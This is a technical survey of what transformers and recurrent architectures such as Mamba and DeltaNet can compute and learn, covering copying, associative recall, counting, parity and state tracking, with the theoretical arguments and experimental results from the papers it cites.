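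A short convolution can supply the missing step without a full layer. It mixes neighbouring tokens, which can put information about A into the key at B's position. Researchers call these keys "smeared". When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a convolution to the keys of a one-layer transformer, its accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. Adding it only to the queries left accuracy at 2%, as we would expect, because the last A's query already contains the right letter. Adding it only to the values also gave 99%. This is harder to explain if the convolution mixes in only earlier tokens, since the value at A's position would still not contain B.

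Chains of lookups are harder still. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with k heads can't follow a chain of k + 1 lookups.

### Copying with a longer key

Copying a string is induction repeated many times. After each letter it writes, the network finds that letter in the original and writes the next one. This fails when a letter occurs twice with different successors. For example, in "banana", an n follows the first two a's, but nothing follows the third.

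A longer key solves the problem. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) constructs a two-layer transformer that looks up the last n tokens together. It can fail only if the same run of n tokens occurs twice in the string. For random strings of length L over an alphabet of D letters, this has probability less than L²/Dⁿ. With 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, the bound is about 0.2 for n = 4 and 0.008 for n = 5. A small increase in n is enough for a much longer string, so the transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of L.

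### Counting the bits in a fixed-size state

A recurrent network must write the copy from its state alone, so every possible string needs a different state. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and telling them apart takes

1,000 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15,600 bits

If the state has too few bits to distinguish all Dᴸ strings, at least two strings lead to the same state, and the network writes the same output for both. Jelassi and colleagues show that a network with a b-bit state can correctly copy at most a fraction 2ᵇ/Dᴸ of the strings. A network whose state is ten bits too small therefore fails on at least 99.9% of them, regardless of how many weights it has or how it updates its state.

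The argument assumes that the strings are random, that every token of the copy must be right, and that the state has bounded precision. Bounded precision is realistic, since networks usually store their numbers in 16 or 32 bits. The other two assumptions hold less strictly for real text.

Text is far more predictable than a random string. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a transformer with about 340 million parameters on web text in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), and its average loss on most tokens was 2.39 nats, or about 3.4 bits. A random token from the same vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. An ideal code based on that model's predictions would fit 1,000 tokens of text into roughly 3,400 bits. Most tasks also need only a name or a phrase from the text, not an exact copy. And if the question comes before the text, the network can ignore everything that doesn't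 match the question.

The states of real networks are often large enough to store the tokens they need. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The counting argument proves that a fixed-size state must fail at some input length, but a network may fail much earlier for other reasons. Transformers use far more memory. By the formula in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a small two-layer transformer of width 64 keeps 8,192 bits for every token it reads.

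### The copying experiments of 2024

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. They also trained an LSTM with 40 million parameters, the largest they could get to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM didn't learn the task.

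In a test of length generalisation, every network was trained to perfect accuracy on strings of up to 50 letters and then given strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters. The transformers declined more gradually, with rotary encoding doing much worse than ALiBi or no positional encoding. An encoding called Hard-ALiBi gave almost perfect copies at length 1,000. It restricts some heads to the last few tokens and lets others attend to the whole input without positional information, and the hand-built copier needs both kinds of head.

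The trained transformer also seemed to use the same method as the hand-built one. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated runs of letters in the strings, accuracy held for runs of up to four letters but fell for longer ones, as we'd expect from a network that looks up the last five letters.

In another task, the networks had to find a short run of letters in a string and output what followed it. When the run was given after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it was given first, so that they could check for it as they read, they generalised perfectly.

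Jelassi and colleagues found the same difference in pretrained language models when they compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models trained on the same text. Given a phone book of at least 70 entries and asked for one number, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. Pythia was also better at copying passages of natural text. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, made both families copy less accurately, but the effect was larger for Mamba. The largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled passages of length 300 correctly.

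Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold the passages. The counting argument therefore doesn't explain these failures, which they attribute to an architectural bias that makes copying easier for transformers.

### Multi-query recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues had already found a similar gap in language models in *Zoology* (2023). They trained 17 models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to compare attention with gated convolutions. A gated convolution combines tokens using filters that are the same for every input, then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by another transformed copy of the input. The gated-convolution models had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) up to 2.1 points higher than the attention models.

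Arora and colleagues found that 6.4% of tokens accounted for 82% of the gap on average. Each of these tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the same text and was rare enough in the training data to make memorisation unlikely. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

This was puzzling because gated convolutions had solved associative recall perfectly as a toy problem. But each sequence in the toy problem had only one query, always in the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall, which has several queries per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. After A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, for example, the network receives the keys A, C, F, E and B and must output 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

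Two-layer transformers of width 64 solved this task at every length from 64 to 512. Gated convolutions scored above 90% only when their width was at least the sequence length. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between a key and its earlier occurrence, which varies between inputs. A fixed filter must handle each distance separately, while attention compares the tokens directly.

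They checked this explanation by adding three attention layers to a gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters. Applying attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the text reduced perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. Applying it at randomly chosen tokens increased perplexity to 12.94. So the model benefited from attention where it could look something up.

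### How much of the gap was tuning?

Arora and colleagues tried only four learning rates per architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a finer search over learning rates let Mamba solve multi-query recall on sequences much longer than its hidden size. This is consistent with the counting argument. The hardest setting has 64 pairs, or 128 tokens of 13 bits each, for a total of 1,664 bits, and even 64 numbers of 32 bits can hold 2,048 bits.

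They also repeated the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues:

| Network | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Making Mamba deeper to match the transformer's parameter count barely helped, but making it wider, which enlarges the state in each layer, let it solve the task. The result of a comparison at equal parameter counts can therefore depend on whether the added parameters go into depth or width.

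Even after tuning, Hyena, one of the gated convolutions, fell well short of attention at small widths. Mamba worked only in a narrow range of learning rates, whereas DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, was about as robust as a transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba has this sensitivity because it shrinks its old state at each step, which also shrinks the training signal from distant tokens. At a factor of 0.9 per step, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps.

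They conclude that the two kinds of architecture differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. This seems right for the lengths they tested. But a state with too few bits can't store a long random string, whatever the learning rate.

### How much a tuned state can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how recall depends on the size of the state, again with a search over learning rates. They studied linear attention, which removes the softmax and can therefore store the past in a single matrix S:

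Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ

If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly its value. However, only d such keys fit in d dimensions. With more than d keys, the keys overlap, and the output includes parts of other values.

DeltaNet reduces one kind of interference by erasing before it writes:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

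If the same key of length 1 is stored first with value B and later with value D, plain linear attention returns B + D, while DeltaNet with β = 1 returns only D. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) says that the DeltaNet family has more capacity than models that write additively, but still reads from the matrix in the same way.

On multi-query recall, softmax attention solved every setting, while the linear designs levelled off. With a vocabulary of 8,192, plain linear attention and DeltaNet could retrieve roughly one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Changing the number of weights while keeping the state the same size made little difference, so the limit comes from memory. But it is much lower than the counting limit, because 32 numbers hold 512 bits even at 16 bits each, and specifying one pair takes only 24 bits.

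The states in language models are large enough to store many pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on gradually longer lists. From a list of 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token input, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

### Adding some attention back

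Hybrid architectures combine recurrent layers with attention. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared them with pure transformers and two versions of Mamba, using learning-rate sweeps and models of about 150 to 160 million parameters. In one task, the networks had to find a pair of tokens in a sequence of up to 100 and output the three tokens after it. The hybrids learned this with a tenth of the data that the pure Mamba models needed, and faster than the transformers. Even one attention block after every four Mamba blocks gave a large improvement over Mamba alone.

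The hybrids also stayed nearly perfect on longer sequences until about ten times the training length, whereas transformers with rotary encoding generalised poorly. This test used only the hybrids with the most attention layers, so it doesn't show that a few attention layers are enough for length generalisation.

The ranking was different for position retrieval, where the network sees 200 tokens, then one of them again, and must output that token's position in the sequence. Transformers with rotary encoding reached 95% accuracy after about 7 million examples and hybrids after about 12 million. The pure state-space models didn't reach it within 20 million, even with larger states. They first learned the positions near the beginning and end of the sequence, then slowly learned those closer to the middle, while the transformer learned all positions at about the same time.

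In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the gap was even larger. Transformers reached the lowest loss that the noise allows, while four other designs stayed well above it, even with 30 times as many training steps. Two of these, H3 and Hyena, were designed with associative recall in mind. But Gonon and colleagues didn't test Mamba, DeltaNet or any hybrid, so their result is little evidence about how newer recurrent designs would perform.

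### What ordinary text teaches

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that language models with linear attention have trouble with recall in a text of 4,096 tokens, even though a single recurrent layer can learn to retrieve thousands of pairs. They trained four such models and a softmax transformer on the same 15 billion tokens. The losses differed by at most 0.04 nats on most tokens, but the linear models were 0.12 to 0.22 nats worse on tokens that completed a rare pair from earlier in the text.

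The gap was widest when the network had an exact cue to something far back. For the second mention of a rare token, at least 512 tokens after the first, the gap was 0.52 to 0.85 nats if both mentions followed the same token, and at most 0.20 nats if they followed different tokens.

Question-answering tests can hide this difference. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced answers in TriviaQA's supporting documents and checked whether the models gave the replacement. With the original questions, the softmax transformer did so 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the answer, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%.

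One likely reason is that ordinary text gives little practice in recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that longer context makes easier to predict. They left the architecture and the number of tokens unchanged. Making both changes in just the last 20% of training closed the gap on distant rare pairs but made general prediction slightly worse. Making them throughout the training of one linear model improved its recall further without worsening general prediction further. However, the softmax transformer in the comparison had ordinary training, and the same changes might improve it too.

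## Counting, majority and parity

The heads in the previous section put nearly all of their weight on one position, but a head can also weight every position equally, which is called uniform attention. If a head's query and key matrices are all zeros, every score is 0, each of the n positions gets a weight of 1/n, and the head returns the average of the values. As in the hand-coded adders, the result is an average rather than a sum, which makes some kinds of counting much easier than others.

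### Majority and the size of the signal

In the majority task, the network must decide whether more than half the bits are 1. If k of the n bits are 1 and each head value is the bit itself, a uniform head returns k/n. For 1 0 1 1 0 this is 0.6, and the network only has to compare it with 0.5. One head in one layer is enough at every length. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers that learned majority and also solved inputs longer than those in training.

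However, flipping one bit moves the average by only 1/n, which is 0.01 at n = 100 and 0.0001 at n = 10,000. To separate 5,000 ones from 5,001 in a string of 10,000 bits, the network must distinguish 0.5 from 0.5001. A common 16-bit number format has steps of about 0.0005 just above 0.5, so both would round to 0.5. This weakness is easy to miss on random data, because the number of ones in a random string of 10,000 bits typically differs from 5,000 by about 50.

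An exact count needs more than the average, because the strings 1 0 and 1 0 1 0 both average 0.5 but contain different numbers of ones. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a layer without position encodings gives the same output for a sequence and that sequence written twice, so the network has to get the length n from elsewhere. A uniform head can supply 1/n, as in the 36-parameter adder, if the value it averages is 1 at a single position, such as a start marker, and 0 everywhere else. Dividing the average k/n by 1/n then gives the count k.

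Comparing two counts doesn't require n, since both fractions have the same denominator. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can also test any combination of polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds the product of two others.

Training doesn't always produce these methods. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a single-layer encoder failed to learn to count in parallel. The paper also considers adding 1 to a running total in each layer, but a network with N layers could then count only to about N. The language model in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) uses a marker to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Some of its attention heads attend only to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over later tokens. These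 heads switch at different distances from the line break, and the sum of their outputs represents the count.

### Counting one token among many

Suppose a network receives the sequence a a b b a c c d a and must output the number of times the last token occurs, which is 4. Yehudai and colleagues show that the best method depends on the width d of the network's vectors and the number m of tokens in the vocabulary.

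If d is at least m, each token can have its own entry. A uniform head then returns a histogram with 4/9 for a, 2/9 for b, 2/9 for c and 1/9 for d. The residual stream adds the last token's embedding, which raises the entry for a to 13/9. An MLP can subtract 1 from every entry and set negative results to zero, which leaves only 4/9. Multiplying by n gives 4.

With a larger vocabulary, tokens have to share directions. For example, four tokens can be embedded in two dimensions so that a and c are opposite vectors, and b and d are opposite vectors at right angles to them. The sequences a c a and b d a then have the same average and the same last token, so no MLP can tell from these that a occurs twice in the first and once in the second. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary size m is at least twice the embedding dimension d, then for every choice of embeddings the histogram method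 has an error of order √n on some inputs.

The network can avoid this interference by attending only to tokens that match the query. If the matching tokens have high enough scores, each of the k copies gets 1/k of the weight. One entry of the value can be 1 at the last position and 0 elsewhere, so that the head returns 1/k. This needs a width of only about log m, and it doesn't need n. But the scores must grow with log n, as they do for induction, and an MLP must turn 1/k into k.

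Yehudai and colleagues state that this inversion requires an MLP whose width is proportional to n. That seems right if the MLP has to output every count exactly. It is easier if the output only has to round to the correct count, because a single straight segment can cover the counts from 100 to 110 with an error below 0.25. By a rough calculation, a width proportional to √n would be enough in that case.

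The threshold at d = m therefore applies to the histogram method, not to all ways of counting. Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with any fixed number of layers, based on how tightly m embeddings must crowd together in d dimensions. If no embedding is longer than R, some two of them are at most

2R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

apart. A network with bounded weights must treat these two tokens almost alike. It therefore can't give the right counts both when a long run of the queried token comes before the query and when a long run of the other token does. But two vectors of length R are never more than 2R apart anyway, so for a vocabulary of 50,000 the formula tells us something about crowding only if d is 15 or less.

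Finding the count of the most frequent token is harder for one layer. With h heads and p bits of precision, the product dhp must grow in proportion to the smaller of m and n. The proof resembles the Alice and Bob puzzle in the previous section. Each writes down a set of distinct tokens, and the highest count is 2 if their sets overlap and 1 otherwise. Attention has to carry enough information to distinguish these cases. A width of d = m is enough, because the network can then build the full histogram.

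Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers of width 16, 32 and 64 to report the frequency of every token. As the vocabulary grew from 16 to 512, the relative error rose to that of always guessing the average count, n/m. Extra width, layers or heads delayed this but didn't prevent it. The results are consistent with the idea that crowded embeddings make counting hard, but performance declined steadily, which is weak evidence for a sharp change at d = m. The networks also had to produce all m counts, whereas the theory of query counting concerns only one. A network trained on sequences of 50 tokens failed as soon as the sequences became longer.

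### Parity and Hahn's argument

Parity is the task of deciding whether k, the number of ones in an input of n bits, is odd. For 1 0 1 1 0 the answer is yes, and flipping any bit changes it to no. The average k/n still determines the answer, but the answer changes every time k increases by 1. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a solution for ordinary feed-forward networks that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. It uses n hidden units to test whether k is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n, then adds the odd-numbered results and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For k = 3 this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The method needs another hidden unit for each additional bit, whereas a transformer has to handle every length with the same weights.

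Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, argued that such a transformer can't remain confident about parity on long inputs. His argument uses these premises:

1. The weights and the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as n grows, and all embeddings are bounded. Every attention score then lies between −A and A, for some constant A.
2. Attention uses softmax. Together with the bound on the scores, this means that no position gets a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). With A = 2, the limit is about 0.55 at n = 100 and 0.0055 at n = 10,000.
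3. The remaining operations are smooth in the sense that changing their input by a small amount changes their output by at most a constant times that amount. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

Flipping the bit at position i may change the vector there by a fixed amount, but the change reaches other positions only through attention, which scales it down to order 1/n. In the next layer, each of those positions receives another small share of the change at i, plus an average of changes that are already of order 1/n. The constants multiply from layer to layer, but the number of layers is fixed, so the output at the last position changes by at most a constant divided by n.

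The two strings have opposite parities, so a network reading long strings must assign almost equal probabilities to opposite answers. Its loss approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for guessing. This doesn't limit its accuracy, because a probability of 0.5001 for the right answer still counts as correct. Hahn explains that proving comparably strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He does prove that parity is impossible under hard attention, a simplified model in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. In that model, fixing some of the bits can keep the heads' attention on those bits, so that the output no longer depends on most of the others.

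Hahn's argument also covers tasks that are much easier than parity. A network that only has to report the first bit must still change its answer when that bit flips. For this task the first premise is too restrictive, since scores that grow with log n let a head keep a constant share of its attention on one position. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on this task with 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on 1,000-bit strings. Multiplying the attention scores by log n gave perfect accuracy. This change doesn't remove the difficulty with parity, because parity depends on every bit.

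### A transformer that solves parity

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. It puts a marker at position 0 and counts it in the length n, so the string 1 0 1 1 0 has n = 6 and k = 3, where k is the number of 1s.

In the first layer, a uniform head computes k/n = 3/6 and also gets 1/n = 1/6 from the marker. The position encoding supplies i/n at position i. From these, the MLP at each position computes

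[ReLU(k − i + 1) − 2 ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i − 1)] / n

which is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. The network has now marked position 3, and it only remains to find out whether the marked position is odd or even.

The position encoding also contains an entry that alternates between +1 and −1. In the second layer, one head uses this entry to give more weight to odd positions and another to give more weight to even ones. Subtracting the second head's result from the first gives, for even n,

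s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign if k is odd. The constant c sets how strongly each head prefers its positions. With c = 1, the example gives s = 0.042 and a probability of 0.511 that the number of ones is odd. A string with an odd number of ones gets about 0.50004 at n = 100 and 0.500000004 at n = 10,000. The construction satisfies all of Hahn's premises, and its confidence falls as his argument predicts, but the answer is always right. Chiang and Cholak confirmed perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

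Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by √(variance + ε). If ε is 0, the vector (s, −s) becomes (1, −1) for any positive s, however small, and (−1, 1) for any negative s. An arbitrarily small change near s = 0 can therefore reverse the output, so the third premise fails. In practice, ε is a small positive number, such as 0.00001, to prevent division by zero. With that value, one normalisation can enlarge a vector at most about 316 times, and the loss grows with n again.

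Chiang and Cholak tried many settings but couldn't find these weights by training, even when they gave a transformer the same layers, heads and position encodings as the hand-built one. They also varied the single weight that produces k/n, whose correct value is 1, and the loss oscillated rapidly on either side of that value. This happens because a small error in the weight can flip the parity. In a string with 50 ones, a weight of 1.02 turns the count into 51, which is odd. With 5,000 ones, an error of 0.0002 has the same effect.

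Parity is hard for transformers to learn, even though a short program can compute it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that two nested majority tests are enough. The first test checks, at each 1, whether more than half of all the ones have appeared by that point. The second checks whether the answer was yes at more than half of the ones, which is true exactly when the total number of ones is odd. With three ones, the answers are no, yes, yes. With four, they are no, no, yes, yes, which is not a majority. Transformers learn majority easily, so a short program made of learnable parts can still be hard to learn.

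### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin instead explain the difficulty by how strongly a function depends on individual bits. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and let x⊕i be the string x with bit i flipped. The sensitivity of a function f at x, and its average over all strings of length n, are

s(x, f) = ¼ Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x⊕i)|²

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

If the outputs are also +1 or −1, each flip that changes the answer adds 1, so s(x, f) counts those flips. For majority on three bits, no single flip changes the answer for the two strings whose bits are all equal, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings. The average sensitivity is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5, compared with 3 for parity.

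| Function | Average sensitivity | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | 8 | 80 |
| Parity | n | 100 | 10,000 |

Flipping a single bit changes the majority only when the string is almost balanced, and then about half of the bits have this effect. Such strings become rarer as n grows, so majority's average sensitivity grows with √n rather than n. Nesting one majority inside another multiplies their average sensitivities, and √n × √n gives n, the average sensitivity of parity.

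### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin first show that a transformer this sensitive must have either large weights or layer normalisation that divides by a very small number. Averaging shrinks the effect of each bit, and one of these has to enlarge it again. For parity, if the weights stay bounded, the average square of the enlargement from normalisation must grow at least roughly as √n. For majority, they predict no such growth on average.

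Large enlargement happens when the entries of a vector are almost equal, so that their variance is close to zero. It is fragile because a small random change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal and the enlargement much smaller. The changed network is then much less sensitive to its input and computes a different function.

The main theorem turns this into a statement about the loss. When all the weights of a transformer with outputs +1 and −1 move a small distance in a random direction, the expected squared change in the output is at least about asₙ(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. This holds however small the distance, provided the input is long enough. For parity, the bound is close to 1, the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority, it is about 0.8/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

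A solution to parity must therefore lie at a sharp minimum, a point where the loss is low but rises steeply in most directions. Gradient descent moves in finite steps and tends to find flatter minima, so it may miss such a point. The theorem may also explain why transformers trained on parity generalise so poorly to longer inputs, because weights that are slightly off may work at the training lengths but will fail at some greater length. By contrast, recurrent networks can compute parity with a state that changes at every 1, and transformers do well when they write out intermediate steps.

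To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained separate transformers for each input length from 4 to 30 on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean, with ten random seeds each. They measured sharpness, meaning how much the output changed when they added small random noise to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the other functions. As the theory predicts, the parity networks also needed larger weights or more enlargement from normalisation at greater lengths.

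In 39 successful training runs on parity at n = 25, the loss stayed high and then dropped suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Networks can therefore learn parity at a short fixed length with a suitable set-up, even though those of Altabaa and colleagues couldn't fit 8 bits.

In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and then had the transformers label all 1,024. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on the full set of labels also reached flatter minima for these functions than for the originals. This supports the idea that transformers fill gaps in their training data with less sensitive functions. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues that links low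 sensitivity to flatter minima for functions whose inputs are not bits.

The theory does not fully explain how the shape of the loss affects training. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to converge, so their sharpness measurements describe only the solutions that training found, not how often it failed. The theorem applies in the limit of long inputs and does not specify the length at which difficulties should begin. It also covers only transformers without a causal mask, but most language models have one.

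### Parity over a few hidden bits

In sparse parity, the answer depends on only k of the n bits, and the network has to learn which ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses 3 hidden bits among 100 and 4 among 50, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses 3 among 40 with a one-block transformer. The average sensitivity is k for any n, so by the sharp-minimum argument, the task should not get harder as the input grows. A transformer can find the k positions through their position encodings and compute the parity of those bits with an MLP.

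The hard part is finding the right bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100, and if the inputs are uniformly random, no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about the answer. Training can still succeed when k is small. Hahn and Rofin cite work by Edelman and colleagues in which transformers learned sparse parities well. For two hidden bits, *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) shows that transformers need fewer parameters than feed-forward networks. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that the problem gets harder as k increases, and *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that gradient methods with finite precision can't solve the general problem in polynomial time on uniform inputs.

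Unbalanced inputs make the search easier, and *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* shows that a one-layer transformer can then solve the task. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.75 and three bits are hidden. The answer is "odd" 62.5% of the time when a given hidden bit is 1, but only 37.5% of the time when it is 0. The value of an irrelevant bit doesn't change how often the answer is "odd", so the network can identify the hidden bits one at a time.

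Parity over all n bits involves no search for the relevant bits, because every bit counts. Parities are usually said to be hard to learn because two parities over different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so gradients give very little indication of which set is correct. This argument proves that every such training method fails on some parity, but not that it fails on parity over all bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a noisy version of gradient descent fails on any fixed parity above a minimal size, including parity over all bits, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. These networks have no attention, so the difficulty isn't specific to attention.

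*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs pairwise. For parity over all n bits, these networks have no bad local minima of the kind the paper considers, so a downhill path exists even from a half-learned state. But any such path has order at least n/2, so roughly speaking, it can't be detected from the low-order derivatives used in training. If transformers behave similarly, training on parity would have to cross a nearly flat region before reaching a very narrow minimum. This would fit the long plateau and sudden drop that Hahn and Rofin observed at 25 bits.

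## Keeping a running state

Parity is much easier for a network that reads one bit at a time, because it only has to store whether the number of ones so far is odd. This is a simple case of state tracking, in which each new token updates a running result and the network must output that result.

Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is harder because the order of the updates matters. Suppose three cups stand in positions 0, 1 and 2, with a ball under the cup in position 0. If we swap the cups in positions 0 and 1, then those in positions 1 and 2, the ball moves to position 1 and then to position 2. In the opposite order, the first swap leaves the ball where it is and the second moves it to position 1. Updates commute if their order makes no difference, so these two swaps don't commute.

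Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same problem appears in stories where people trade coins and in Python code that swaps entries of a list. They also prove that a list of chess moves can encode any sequence of rearrangements of five objects, if each move gives only its starting and target squares. Standard chess notation also gives the type of piece, which may make tracking easier.

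### Parity with one multiplication

A recurrence can compute parity with a single number h that starts at 1. The network multiplies h by −1 for each 1 and by +1 for each 0:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, +1 and −1. It ends at −1, so the number of ones is odd. The same weights work for sequences of any length, and the two possible states never get closer together.

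Many linear recurrent networks allow only multipliers between 0 and 1, so that old information can fade but never grow. Multiplication alone then can't turn a positive state negative. These networks also add something at each step, so the full update for a 1 is

h → ah + b

On a string of ones, the state would have to alternate between two values. But if a isn't negative, the update never reverses the order of two states, so if the first 1 raises the state, no later 1 can lower it. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a state that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Odd and even counts soon give states too close together for the network to distinguish. With a = 1 and b = 1, the state counts the ones, but a later layer still has to decide whether an arbitrarily large number is odd.

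### Why diagonal updates can't follow swaps

Negative multipliers solve parity but not the cups problem. In Mamba and many other linear recurrent networks, the matrix that updates the state is diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier and the entries don't mix. These updates commute because ordinary multiplication does. A state that changes only by multiplication therefore ends up the same for both orders of the two swaps, even though the ball ends up in different places.

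The added term b complicates the argument, because h → −h and h → h + 1 don't commute. But the updates must also combine the way the swaps do. Doing the same swap twice restores the cups, and so does alternating the two swaps until each has happened three times.

Suppose each arrangement of the cups corresponds to one state vector, and let h be one entry of that vector. Repeating a swap undoes it, so its update must either leave h alone or reflect it, as in h → b − h. If the two swaps reflect h as b − h and c − h, then doing one after the other shifts h by c − b, and doing this three times shifts it by 3(c − b). This returns the cups to where they started, so the shift must be zero, which means that b = c and the reflections are identical. It's also impossible for one swap to reflect h while the other leaves it alone, because the same sequence would then reflect h three times, and three reflections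 don't cancel. The two swaps therefore have the same effect on every entry, and a single layer can record only whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

### Five items and a fixed number of layers

A transformer could use one layer per update, but a fixed number of layers would then limit the length of the input. The argument that no other method would let it track five items for inputs of every length relies on circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates.

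TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using a number of gates polynomial in the input length n. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. As Merrill and colleagues recount, if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows no faster than log n bits, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Roughly, this is because attention consists mainly of large sums, and circuits with threshold gates can add n numbers in constant depth.

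NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth of order log n when each gate has at most two inputs. Tracking rearrangements of five items is in NC¹, and Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is complete for the class, meaning that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a tracking problem. If TC⁰ circuits could track five items, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal.

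The last premise is that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no transformer of fixed depth and log n precision can track five items for inputs of every length. The argument doesn't establish the length at which a particular transformer will fail, and it doesn't rule out using a deeper transformer for longer inputs.

### Shortcuts

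The argument applies to five items but not to three or four, because we can break rearrangements of fewer items down into sums. With three cups, a swap moves a ball from position x to position c − x, where the positions wrap round at 3. The number c is 1 for the swap of positions 0 and 1, 0 for the swap of positions 1 and 2, and 2 for the swap of positions 0 and 2. After three swaps, the ball is at

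c₃ − c₂ + c₁ − x

The alternating signs account for the order of the swaps, and the rest is a sum, which attention can compute over all the swaps at once. If some tokens leave the cups alone, an earlier layer can count the swaps to find the signs. Tracking four items takes a few more stages of this kind, but tracking five can't be broken into such stages. Mathematicians call a set of updates solvable if it can be broken down this way.

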